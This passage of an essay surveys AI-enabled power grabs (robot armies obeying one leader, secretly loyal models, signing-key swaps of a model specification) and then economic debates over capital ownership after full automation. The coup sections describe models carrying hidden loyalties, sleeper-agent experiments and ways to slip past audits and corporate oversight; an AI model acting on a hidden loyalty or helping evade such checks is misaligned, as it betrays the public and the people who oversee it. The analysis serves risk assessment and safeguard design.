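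A president could make a plausible case for a robot army loyal to one person, because military AI already follows instructions and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Davidson told AXRP that such an army would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that the text forbids it, because nobody wrote it with robots in mind.

To seize power by replacing soldiers or officials with AI, a leader would need systems that can do those jobs completely, that the state has already deployed widely, and that obey the leader even when the orders are illegal. Engineers may develop systems that meet the first condition even if no one wants a coup. The other two conditions depend on procurement and design decisions, which legislators and courts could influence years before a crisis.

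Heads of state are best placed to demand this kind of loyalty across a government, but a chief executive could demand it within a company. Replacing researchers with AI that follows any lawful order would remove many of the people who might notice and report a plan to misuse the company's models, though it would not give the executive control of a country.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve the public while secretly serving one person. Forethought thinks leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk because they oversee how the models are made, though officials or foreign governments might also try to create such a system. One compromised model could affect many systems, because a whole AI workforce can be built from it.

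The hidden loyalty would have to survive further training and inspections, and the compromised AI would have to reach the armed forces or another powerful institution. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they get a chance to act on them. These experiments show that a simple hidden loyalty is possible, but they are weak evidence that one could survive a determined search by a rival company or an army.

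Davidson himself gives good reasons for doubt. He told AXRP that current models are too unreliable for anyone to get away with this easily, and that a test invented five years later could still expose an old model. An army would also use hundreds of specialised systems, rather than have a company's general-purpose model directly run every weapon, and reviewers already worried about Chinese sabotage would examine them. Davidson thinks secretly controlling all of them might be impossible.

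### Exclusive access and a company's lead

A few people could also gain power by having much better AI than everyone else. They could use it to plan a political campaign, find weaknesses in the law, break into military computers or design new weapons. They would lose much of this advantage if their opponents had equally good AI, so how much power a company's insiders have depends partly on how far the company is ahead of its rivals.

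Automated research could make a short lead much more important. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone will produce three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. Forethought compares three years of progress to the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. A company four months ahead could have that advantage over a rival that had not yet automated its research. The rival might stay only four months behind, because its own research would speed up four months later, but the leader would have had those months to act. The leader could also try to extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

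One company may not pull so far ahead. As the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls, poorer developers can copy frontier models a year or two later. Forethought also cites data in which only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. It still expects the number of frontier projects to fall, because staying at the frontier costs about 2.5 times as much each year and governments may merge projects. If the number doesn't fall, a coup by one company's leader would be much harder.

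Having several companies protects against a coup only if they can check each other. Suppose each of two companies independently has a 10% chance of being run by someone who would attempt a coup. If one company is far ahead, only its leader matters, and the chance of an attempt that nobody can check is 10%. If the two are level and each can inspect and shut down the other's systems, both leaders must be willing, and the chance of that is 1%. But if they are level and neither can check the other, the chance that at least one makes an attempt rises to 19%. Davidson's proposal to AXRP resembles the 1% case, because one company's AI might control a military robot while another company's AI could switch it off.

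Power can also become concentrated within a company. In April 2025, many AI company employees could use models with few safety restrictions, while the public got restricted versions months later. Forethought expects companies to limit staff access as models become more dangerous. Anthropic had a sound safety reason to withhold Mythos from the public, but an executive could give the same reason for keeping a stronger model from most employees. A government veto over release would not prevent an executive from restricting access within the company.

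### A company head, a president and a general

The table compares three people who might attempt a coup. The column on the general is partly inference, because Davidson says much less about military officials than about the other two, although Forethought names them among the most likely plotters.

| | Company head | Head of state | Military commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | First access to the best models | Legal authority and political supporters | Existing command over armed forces |
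| What is missing | Legitimacy and an army | Direct control of AI development | Political legitimacy and control of AI development |
| Most useful kind of AI | Secretly loyal, or unavailable to others | Openly loyal | Openly loyal, in weapons |
| Main obstacle | Discovery | Courts, legislators and officials | Other officers and civilian leaders |

A company head needs less help than a president or a general to get powerful AI, but more help to use it. Davidson sees few effective checks on AI chief executives, some of whom also have a far larger share of the votes than of the stock. But a company head would have to hide a plan to take over a country until it was nearly complete, while a president can act in public, claim that each step is legitimate and defeat opponents one by one. Generals already command soldiers, but Davidson thinks the people who buy and set up military AI may have more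 chance to change whom it obeys than the officers who direct it in the field.

This comparison can't show which of the three is most likely to succeed. Company heads would lose one of their best options if hidden loyalties proved easy to detect, and presidents and generals would lose one of theirs if the armed forces refused to buy robots that obey one person. The answer also depends on which leaders want more power, and studying the means available to them reveals little about that. Davidson told AXRP that there were considerations on both sides and did not rank the routes.

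### Amodei's ranking

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did rank the actors who worry him, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He considered who has the most access to AI, who already has the most political power and who has a history of repression. His list, in order of severity, was:

1. the Chinese Communist Party
2. democracies that are competitive in AI
3. other non-democratic countries with large data centres
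4. AI companies.

China comes first because it combines strong AI companies, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Amodei wants democracies to have powerful AI so that they can defend themselves, but fears they could use it against their own citizens. Most countries in the third group can't build frontier models, but they could seize the data centres on their territory and run models there.

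Amodei includes AI companies among the possible threats, though he admits that this is awkward for the CEO of one. They have data centres, frontier models, expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users, whom he thinks they could "brainwash". But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so many of the steps towards an AI autocracy would be illegal or very suspicious if a company took them. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. A month later, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the power that a few company leaders had gained "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

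Anthropic has an interest in this ranking, since it puts companies last and supports Amodei's case for denying chips to Chinese competitors, but his reasons can be assessed separately. His point about legitimacy is consistent with Davidson's view that company heads face a greater risk of exposure. Amodei's greatest fear about autonomous weapons, that too few "fingers on the button" could control a drone army, applies to any government with such an army. His list also covers both states dominating other countries and leaders dominating their own, whereas Forethought mostly compares people who might seize power within the same state.

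### Davidson's 10%

Forethought calls the risk of an AI-enabled coup "alarmingly high". Davidson told AXRP's host that the chance of one in the United States was 10%, a number he called "very made up". The description of another interview that month, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025), gives his estimate as 10% over the next 30 years.

He thinks it likely that only a few companies will develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders will want somewhat more influence. He is less sure that anyone will take an extreme action, such as creating a hidden loyalty, or that it will work. To illustrate, he gives two uncertain steps a 40% chance each, or 16% together. If the other steps had a combined chance of about 63%, the overall chance would be 10%.

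Davidson then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the government. If each route had an independent 10% chance, the chance of a coup by either would be 19%. Any figure from 5% to 20% would fit his reasoning about equally well. He considers the risk greater in China and Russia, where the rulers already hold much of the power they would need.

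Adding the 10% to the workshop's 34% for a government-led project, or subtracting it, would be a mistake, because a coup could begin inside such a project, inside a private company or in a president's office.

### Reasons a coup might fail

The state's monopoly on force is the most obvious obstacle to a company seizing power. Arms manufacturers have supplied armies for generations, and Davidson told AXRP that he knew of none that had used its weapons to seize power. His explanations are that soldiers loyal to the law operate the weapons and that several manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a company with a large enough lead might supply the AI behind most of the weapons. Until both happen, the monopoly on force strongly protects against companies. It offers much less protection against a head of state, who already commands the armed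 forces.

Forethought also considers whether a small group could secretly build its own robot army. The group wouldn't need the military to buy anything, but it would need factories as well as AI. Davidson thinks the feasibility of this depends on how much superintelligent AI could achieve with little physical infrastructure, which nobody knows.

Companies also depend on chips and electricity. Their largest data centres are few, visible and hard to move, so a government that suspected a plot could cut off the power. But officials might have no warning if an AI's loyalty to the plotters were hidden. Amodei expects that drones could carry their own AI, and switching off a data centre might not stop them. Switching it off could also shut down government services if they depended on the same models, as they do in the race ending of AI 2027.

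Staff can resist by refusing to work or by telling the press. Davidson agrees that a company could not ask all its employees to keep a coup secret. But he argues that the leader might no longer need most of them, and could involve only the few who do the final training and testing of a model. Staff resistance is therefore strongest before AI takes over the research, which is also when the AI is least able to help with a coup.

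Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that a leader who gave an AI a hidden loyalty would have to wonder whether it was hiding other goals too. He argued that even a company head who was 95% sure of the AI's loyalty should be put off by the remaining 5% chance of helping AI to take over, because the heads of AI companies already have comfortable lives. Davidson replied that a company might already be accepting that risk by selling its AI everywhere, and that making the AI loyal to its leader need not raise the risk much. But he conceded that a plotter would probably have to spread the AI through the armed forces faster than a cautious company would. The risk would mainly deter leaders who take the danger of uncontrolled AI seriously, not reckless ones.

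Close competition between countries may not protect citizens from their own governments. Amodei warns that several powers might have equally good AI, so that none could conquer the rest, but each might use it to repress its own population, which would have no comparable AI. Rival companies within a country are a better safeguard against a domestic coup, provided the government has not merged them or taken exclusive control of their models.

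### One government project or several companies

A government project would take power from company heads, but it could give it to someone else. Forethought illustrates this with a fictional official, Nathan Reeves, whom the US government puts in charge of all frontier AI development in 2030. Reeves replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him. The military then deploys systems that are secretly loyal to him, and he uses them to overthrow the president. No outside organisation can detect the problem, because none has comparable AI.

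With a single project, no independent developer knows enough to audit its models, no competitor gives it a reason to share its best systems, and every agency that relies on it has the same weakness. These problems would arise even if the companies merged voluntarily. For example, a consortium that trained one shared model would lose the benefit of having rivals check each other, though it might keep that benefit if it maintained several independently trained models.

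Centralization could also reduce risk by weakening the race between companies, funding more safety work and making the models harder to steal. Davidson told AXRP that a project carefully designed to prevent coups would probably be safer than the situation in 2025, when little constrained the companies and nothing stopped the executive branch from demanding AI without safety restrictions. He thought several regulated companies would be safer still.

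The project's design therefore matters more than whether the state owns it. Forethought recommends oversight by legislators, courts and ideally allied countries, as well as limits on what any one official can decide. It also recommends letting several organisations sell access to the project's models, and it prefers public-private partnerships to nationalisation. A president planning a coup would have good reason to reject these conditions, and a frightened Congress might not insist on them.

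### Safeguards and who would control them

Forethought's main safeguards appear below. The last column is an inference about where each is weakest.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Who might weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that follows the law and refuses to help with coups | Obedience to a leader's illegal orders | Whoever writes the AI's rules or changes the law |
| Independent audits of models and training records | Hidden loyalties | A company that limits what auditors can see |
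| Military AI from several developers | One company controlling the armed forces | Officials who want only the best system |
| Approval by several people for large military operations | One person commanding a robot army | A president who appoints those people |
| Wide access to strong models, with records of their use | A small group having far better AI | Executives or officials who cite security |

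Specific proposals include giving autonomous weapons an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement, and a rule against firing on the country's own citizens. Another is that AI inside a company should not help executives escape oversight by the board or shareholders. This is one of the few places where investors appear in the analysis, since a chief executive who seized power would take control from them as well as from the public.

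Wider access to hacking or weapons tools could help criminals and terrorists. Forethought therefore wants developers to publish AI that is good at strategy and ordinary office work where possible, but to use hacking AI to repair important computer systems before sharing it further. It would also require government supervision of research on new weapons. Where developers can't publish a system, they should give auditors, legislators from more than one party and other trusted groups the same access that the project's leaders have.

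One objection is that anyone powerful enough to stage a coup could first remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company on its own, and that other powerful people would resist losing their access or their vote. Many leaders may also be opportunists, who would seize power if it were easy but would not spend years preparing. Both replies are reasonable. Another argument is that powerful people should all support safeguards because none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. This argument weakens over time, because a leader with a long lead in AI would know that they were in that position.

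The safeguards might also give power to whoever runs them. Officials who feared a coup by a company could use that fear to install their allies as the company's overseers. Forethought raises this problem for a committee that would interpret unclear rules for AI. If military AI always deferred to the committee, its members could stage a coup. Courts don't have this power today, because soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the right to govern. Forethought suggests training AI to predict what a reasonable committee acting in good faith would decide, but somebody would still have to define "reasonable".

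AI that strictly follows the law would not stop a leader who changed the law first, as elected autocrats often do. It might also prevent justified resistance. On AXRP, Filan pointed out to Davidson that the United States itself began with an illegal break from Britain, and asked what law-abiding AI would do if part of a country tried to leave today. Davidson said he had not thought much about how often lawbreaking had led to good results. If California declared independence, human soldiers would each have to decide whether to fight, but the designers of an automated army would have made at least part of that decision years earlier, perhaps without realising it.

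## Economic models in which capital owners gain most

Wealth can become extremely concentrated without anyone breaking the law. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can do all the work, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when that happened, or to their heirs, unless governments redistribute it. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim, in a 2013 book, that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

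### Why more capital used to raise wages

Capital means everything productive other than labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. In developed countries its owners have usually received between 20% and 40% of national income, and workers the rest. The owners' fraction, called the capital share, stayed fairly stable even though the amount of capital grew enormously.

Trammell and Patel explain the stability with hammers. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer adds little. As the number of hammers grows, each one earns less for its owner, while each hour of work becomes more valuable because workers are better equipped. Someone who saves more raises her own income but slightly lowers the return to every other owner. If returns fall fast enough, owners as a group earn less than before.

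More capital lowers the share of income going to its owners if capital and labour are gross complements, and raises it if they are gross substitutes. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. But Equitable Growth's *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity of substitution* describes work by the economists Karabarbounis and Neiman, who found that capital and labour were already gross substitutes. If they are right, AI would strengthen an existing trend instead of reversing one, and the forecast would change little.

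### How one number reverses the result

Economists often describe production with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight on capital. The elasticity σ measures how easily firms switch between capital and labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use about σ% more capital per worker. Capital and labour are gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1.

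In a competitive market, each unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output. Multiplying that by K and dividing by Y gives the capital share:

Capital share = aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

Suppose L = 1 and a = 0.35, so owners receive 35% of income when K = 1. Capital then grows to K = 100 while the number of workers stays the same. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and K^ρ = 10, so owners receive 3.5/(3.5 + 0.65), or about 84% of income. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and K^ρ = 0.01, so they receive 0.0035/(0.0035 + 0.65), or about 0.5%.

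| Case | Capital | Output | Capital share | Owners' total income | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1.00 | 35% | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| σ = 2 | 100 | 17.2 | 84% | 14.5 | 2.70 |
| σ = 0.5 | 100 | 1.53 | 0.5% | 0.008 | 1.52 |

When capital grows a hundredfold, its owners' income falls to about 2% of its former level if σ = 0.5 and rises more than fortyfold if σ = 2. Wages rise in both cases. They rise more when σ = 2, even though labour's share of income collapses, because output grows so much.

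### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel expect AI and robots to push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) above 1. Robots that can build, run and repair other robots stay useful as they multiply, because they don't need more workers to operate them. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work in that state, and might even be well paid.

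This is a much higher threshold than advanced AI, which needs no robots, or AIR-10, the tenfold speed-up in algorithm research. A company could build a system that does all its research years before machines could replace plumbers. Trammell and Patel give no date of their own, but they cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that implied a 25% chance that machines could do all human work by 2058, and a median date just after 2100. Several milestones have since arrived earlier than AI researchers predicted, so those dates may well be too late.

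The prediction about labour's share is firmer than any prediction about wages. In an EA Forum post, Trammell describes cases in which wages hold steady and others in which they fall. If people and robots are perfectly interchangeable, output can take the form Y = AK + BL, and a worker earns B however many robots there are. Wages fall if the robots also crowd people out of scarce land or minerals, and they can fall if production without people becomes so profitable that investors stop funding the tools people use.

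### How equal fortunes drift apart

When a high share of income goes to capital, incomes become about as unequal as the ownership of capital, which is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They estimate well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorer half own 1%. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

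Many poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in a house. A cheap house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or electricity, so its owner would probably gain much less from automation than a shareholder would.

Inequality would then stabilise, at a very high level, if everyone saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, faced the same tax rate and avoided sudden losses. But people differ in how much they save. Suppose two people each earn 10% a year on equal fortunes. One reinvests four-fifths of her earnings, so her fortune grows at 8% a year, and the other reinvests three-fifths of his, so his grows at 6%. After 50 years her fortune has multiplied by 46.9 (1.08⁵⁰) and his by 18.4 (1.06⁵⁰), so she owns about 72% of their combined wealth. After a century she owns about 87%.

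The same arithmetic applies if two investors save equally but one earns a higher return. Rich investors can hire better advisers and buy into young private companies during their fastest growth. The share of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel. By June 2026, Trammell was less worried about this. He told Patel he expected investing in the whole market to keep getting easier, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon.

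Some people save more or earn higher returns than others, but today wages limit the effect on inequality. Saving lowers returns and raises pay, entrepreneurs make new fortunes, and heirs squander old ones. Under full automation, saving would no longer lower returns or raise pay, and AI systems that already have owners would do the entrepreneurs' work. A family that spent its fortune could not earn it back by working. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment for workers who lack it.

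### The case for a global capital tax

Trammell and Patel conclude that inequality would keep growing unless governments taxed capital heavily, with higher rates on larger fortunes. They would tax big inheritances hardest, because people seem to care less about money they leave behind than money they spend themselves. A tax on land and natural resources would distort investment less, but resources bring in only about 5% of global income, so the tax could not raise enough to contain inequality.

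The tax would have to be global because owners can invest elsewhere. If an investor has equal holdings in two countries and one raises its tax, she can leave her existing factories where they are and put all new investment in the other country. At a return of 5% a year, she would have twice as much in the low-tax country after about eight years. At 100%, it would take less than a year. Trammell and Patel fear that a tax haven with no shortage of labour could outgrow all other countries until they could no longer threaten it with sanctions.

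They accept that their tax would slow growth, and by more than a capital tax does today, because saving would determine how fast an automated economy grows. They think anyone who wants to limit inequality would find the slower growth worthwhile. They also see one advantage over present taxes, since governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to make them work hard.

### Albrecht's objections

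In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, perhaps from 30% to 70%. He doubts that it would reach 100%, because savers stop accumulating when the return gets too low. They need a return that covers depreciation (the value their equipment loses each year) plus perhaps 3–5% to make waiting worthwhile. Capital could grow without limit only if the return stayed above that level forever.

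In the example with σ = 2, much depends on depreciation. As capital grows, the return on one more unit falls towards about 12% a year (0.35²), but never below it. The table assumes that savers want a 3% return for waiting and that one unit of output can be turned into one unit of capital.

| Depreciation | Hurdle | Capital when accumulation stops | Final capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | No limit | Approaches 100% |
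| 12% | 15% | 68 | 82% |
| 30% | 33% | 1.2 | 37% |

Albrecht considers 30% depreciation plausible for the newest AI hardware, because each generation of chips makes the last one obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite the same rate for GPUs, the chips that run most AI. But buildings and power lines last much longer, so 30% is too high for capital as a whole. Technology that makes old chips obsolete also makes new capital more productive. If such technology tripled output from the same inputs, the minimum return in the example would rise to about 37%, above even the 33% hurdle.

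Albrecht describes labour's share falling to zero as a knife-edge case, which seems too strong, since whole ranges of these values lead there. Whether owners end up with 82% of income or nearly all of it also matters little for a forecast of who gains most.

Albrecht says the labour share could also fall to zero if capital and labour were perfect substitutes, because labour would then be worthless. In the simplest model of that kind, however, Trammell's Y = AK + BL, a worker still earns B, and the labour share disappears only if capital keeps growing. According to a New Yorker article quoted in ICLE's *Brian Albrecht Quoted in The New Yorker*, critics found the original essay's assumption of perfect substitution unrealistic. But Trammell and Patel need to assume only gross substitution and returns high enough to keep people investing.

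Albrecht's objection to the tax is stronger. If savers insist on a fixed after-tax return, they will respond to the tax by holding less capital until the pre-tax return rises enough to compensate them. Workers then have less equipment and earn less. International coordination would not prevent this, because savers can spend their money instead of moving it abroad.

Suppose a 50% tax on returns after depreciation is added to the case in the middle row of the table. Savers who want 3% must now earn 6% before tax, so the return they require before tax and depreciation rises from 15% to 18%. Capital per worker falls from 68 to about 16, and the wage falls from 2.30 to 1.32. If the government gave workers all the revenue, about 0.47 each, they would have 1.79 and still be worse off than without the tax. The loss is so large because easy substitution between capital and labor makes the amount of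 capital very sensitive to its return, as Albrecht points out.

In the first row, the same tax would raise the hurdle from 8% to 11%, still below the 12% minimum return. Capital would still grow without limit, but more slowly, and whether workers gained would depend on how much growth they gave up in exchange for the payments. Albrecht is mostly concerned with the decades before full automation, when wages still matter, and his warning is most convincing for that period, while Trammell and Patel describe the period after it.

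In January 2026 Trammell and Patel added a note describing an alternative for economies in which capital alone sustains growth. The government could tax consumption at a flat rate and divide the revenue equally among everyone, which would reduce inequality in what people can spend without discouraging saving. But the biggest savers would still accumulate an ever larger share of the capital, so they don't think the tax would be enough for anyone who worries about the political effects of concentrated wealth.

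### Would people still pay for human work?

The technology writer Ben Thompson objects to the premise that human labour would lose its place in the economy. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% do now, as people moved into jobs that nobody had imagined. He expects this to happen again, partly because people want art, company and conversation from other people. He also asks why it would matter who owned the robots if everyone had everything they needed, and doubts that property law would stay the same in such a world.

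The farming precedent is weaker than it seems because displaced farm workers moved to jobs that machines could not do. Full automation would leave only the jobs where customers insist on a human. In his June 2026 conversation with Patel, Trammell argued that no industry has yet automated its whole supply chain. Even for American computers and electronics, only about half of the final value goes to capital once suppliers are included.

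Thompson's point about wanting humans is harder to answer, and Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that it could work even if the preference is mild. He imagines people who value machine-made goods K and human services L according to

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can give these people up to ten units of satisfaction, and human services only one, but people value a good less as they get more of it. If each person supplies one unit of human services, labour receives about 9% of spending when K = 1, 52% when K = 5 and 99% when K = 10. Labour's share is highest when robots produce far more than people do, because almost nobody will then pay for another machine-made good.

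Trammell still expects labour's share to fall. AI would keep inventing new products, so people would not tire of machine-made goods as a whole. The original Coca-Cola went from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today because other companies kept inventing new drinks. Human services also take up time, which people might prefer to spend on better machine-made entertainment. People could also spend their money on other goods, such as land and weapons.

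Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, has developed the opposite case. His paper *What will be scarce?* describes a "relational sector" of work where human involvement is part of what the customer buys. He told Patel about an experiment in which people offered much more for a unique art print by a human than for one by an AI. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print, while their offers for the AI print didn't change. This is evidence that people value a connection with an artist, but the market for unique prints is tiny, and Imas stressed that nobody has the data to say how much of the economy works this way.

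The outcome might depend on how the wealthiest people use their money. Patel remarked that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial-arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. If even a few people always want to accumulate more machines, they will save the most and eventually do most of the spending. In the same conversation, Trammell called a falling labour share his central prediction, "though it could go either way".

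Trammell and Patel want to spread capital partly because owning it brings power. Thompson treats concern about inequality mostly as envy, which covers only part of it.

### Who would hold the assets

Governments could redistribute only income, leaving capital with its present owners, or redistribute the capital as well. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) arranges the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives citizens. The last column of the table is partly inference.

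| Scheme | Who holds the capital | What citizens get | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Existing owners | Gifts | The owners |
| Universal basic income | Existing owners | Cash from taxes, and a vote in elections | A government that cuts the payments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Dividends or services, and an indirect say through the state | Officials who run the fund |
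| Universal basic capital | Individual citizens | Shares and dividends, with votes if the shares carry them | Companies that issue non-voting shares |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Individual citizens | Shares, and the means to redirect or shut down some equipment | Whoever makes or overrides the switches |

Trammell and Ho also mention universal basic services, under which the government would provide food, housing and other necessities directly. They leave aside how to raise the money.

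Unlike a tax, a sovereign wealth fund gives the state shares that it keeps wherever a company moves and could use to vote on how the company is run. If the fund held a majority of the votes in an AI company, the fund's managers could choose the board. This would amount to nationalization, though citizens would control the company only to the extent that they controlled the fund.

Universal basic capital gives the votes to individuals, but someone with one vote among hundreds of millions has little reason to study what a board is doing. Trammell and Ho admit that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say than individually held shares. The kill switches are meant to replace strikes by letting citizens who own particular machines turn them off and stop production, as workers can today by staying at home. Trammell and Ho present the idea as an extreme case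 and acknowledge that badly designed switches on important infrastructure would be dangerous.

They give arguments on both sides about whether citizens need this much control. Democracy spread when industry depended on large numbers of workers who could organise, and it might weaken once industry no longer needs them. Yet every rich country already supports many people whose labour it does not need, especially the elderly. Imas was more worried, and told Patel that people who depend on a government cheque are at the mercy of whoever is in power, whereas shareholders have a property right. But the right shares would be hard to choose, because nobody knows which companies will end up with the profits.

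### From income to control

When Trammell and Patel published their essay, Patel summarized it as a future with the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors "controlling all the galaxies". The essay's model supports the narrower claim that those descendants would receive most of the income. Its CES function doesn't represent decisions, so capital earns the same return whether its owner directs it or leaves everything to a manager.

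A forecast that investors will control advanced AI therefore depends on further assumptions. Courts would have to keep enforcing ownership after the owners had stopped being useful. Investors' shares would have to carry votes, which many shares do not, and investors would have to use those votes. In the hypothetical company with 1,000 shares, outside investors received nine-tenths of the profits but could not elect the board. The state would also have to leave the decisions to the company.

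The biggest fortunes might be made outside AI companies. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people who shipped goods, not to the railways' owners. Imas told Patel that electricity mostly enriched its users, while social media enriched the platforms. If AI turns out like electricity, the richest people might own robot factories or mines, while an AI company with modest profits decided what the robots' models would refuse to do.

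The tax proposal also assumes that the state has more control than its richest citizens, since it must be able to take their capital and stop them from moving it abroad. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation, partly because ordinary people might keep the ability to cause serious damage even when nobody needs their labour. They also accept that a ruler with a robot army could suppress revolts much more easily. Their economic model can't predict which outcome would occur, because it takes the political system as given.

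Concentrated profits might cause investors to lose control. Patel argued in June 2026 that a few companies far ahead of the rest give the government an obvious target, and cited the threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. He hoped that competition would make AI models cheap and interchangeable. Investors would then make less money, and the government would have no single company worth seizing.

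## Whether property rights and share ownership would stay enforceable

A share is useful to its owner only if other people act on it. Suppose the shareholders of an AI company want to stop a training run and the chief executive refuses. The shareholders use the votes recorded in the share register to elect new directors, who dismiss him. If he won't leave, the directors can ask a court to confirm that he has lost his authority, and if he ignores the court, police can remove him from the building.

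A board that dismisses its chief executive rarely has to force him out. Bank staff stop accepting his signature and engineers stop taking his orders because they expect everyone else to side with the board. Economic models of automation leave out all of these people, and advanced AI could replace many of them.

| What the share depends on | Who makes it work now | What could change when AI does the work |
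|---|---|---|
| A register of owners | Brokers and record-keepers | Valuable new businesses could grow up outside the old companies |
| A board that obeys votes | Directors who accept the result | Investors might have to rely on AI to tell them what the company is doing |
| Managers who obey the board | Executives and their staff | AI staff would obey whoever sets their instructions |
| Courts | Judges and lawyers | Disputes could become too fast or complex for human judges |
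| Enforcement of judgments | Police and, in the last resort, soldiers | Robots would obey whoever commands them |

The board's control over managers matters most for decisions about how AI is trained and used. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *On Owning Galaxies* expects future AI to follow a published specification, in which a company sets out how its models should behave. The specification might tell the AI to defer to a corporate board. The commenter argues that a chief executive who wanted the AI to obey him personally would then have to replace the staff who train models to follow the specification, retrain every important model over several months, and hide all this from colleagues and the government. The commenter compares this to the head of a hospital trying to get it to poison the 1% of patients he dislikes.

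Others in the discussion found this too comforting. One replied that Stalin gained control by appointing loyal people to key posts. Another described a quieter method, in which the chief executive keeps the digital key that marks a specification as genuine and replaces the specification at the last moment. This objection is serious because the plan needs very few accomplices. If AI does the company's work and obeys any specification signed with that key, the shareholders' votes count only if the board controls the key. If it does, votes might count for more than they do now, since AI staff would have no personal loyalty to the old chief executive.

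Owners can also lose their wealth without anyone breaking a rule. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* includes a hypothetical scenario in which nobles make the kingdom's laws and finances so complex that other nobles lose their wealth through due process rather than revolution. Company insiders might do something similar by moving the most valuable work into a new firm in which the old shareholders own nothing. AI lawyers would make such schemes cheaper to design, though shareholders could also use AI lawyers to detect them.

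### The case that ownership would fail

Ben Thompson doubts that ownership would survive full automation in its present form. He writes in Stratechery that it would be odd for AI to become that powerful while humans still controlled it under the property laws of 2025, and he thinks it more realistic that nobody would control it. If people did keep control and everything became plentiful, he would expect their understanding of property to change considerably. Owners could not enforce their claims on an AI that nobody controlled, and in a world of plenty voters or rulers might cancel those claims.

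In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's forecast of ever-growing inequality follows from its premises, but he rejects several of them, including some that he thinks their essay leaves unstated. He says the forecast requires people to remain the main owners of capital and to invest sensibly even though AI would understand the economy far better than they do. It also requires everyone to respect private property indefinitely, even when somebody claims a galaxy. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI and compares such claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

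Trammell and Patel explore what follows if AI eventually creates an economy driven by capital and Piketty's model of inequality is right for such an economy. Because their argument is conditional, objections about enforcement don't undermine its reasoning. But those objections do count against Patel's unconditional summary, in which the heirs of today's AI investors end up controlling the galaxies.

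Trammell and Patel's capital tax also makes secure ownership harder to assume, because it needs a government strong enough to take whole fortunes. Mowshowitz calls wealth taxation the "nice" case of not respecting private property. Trammell and Patel come close to agreeing when they say that the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy would presumably be to spread power widely, and that otherwise the state might as well own all the capital and share out the proceeds.

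The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that owners could lose their position even if everyone obeyed the law. He cites the landed aristocracy as a precedent. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories, canals and railways needed huge investment. Yet over the next 100 to 200 years they lost most or all of their influence, in many countries without violence.

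In Millidge's account, the most productive capital changed from land to factories, and much of the growth went to new firms that the landowners didn't own. Landlords also could no longer capture most of what their tenants produced. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set the rent to take nearly all the surplus. He didn't know how much a factory on the same land could earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. Millidge expects people to understand an AI economy even less well than landlords understood factories, which would let independent AI agents build up capital of their own.

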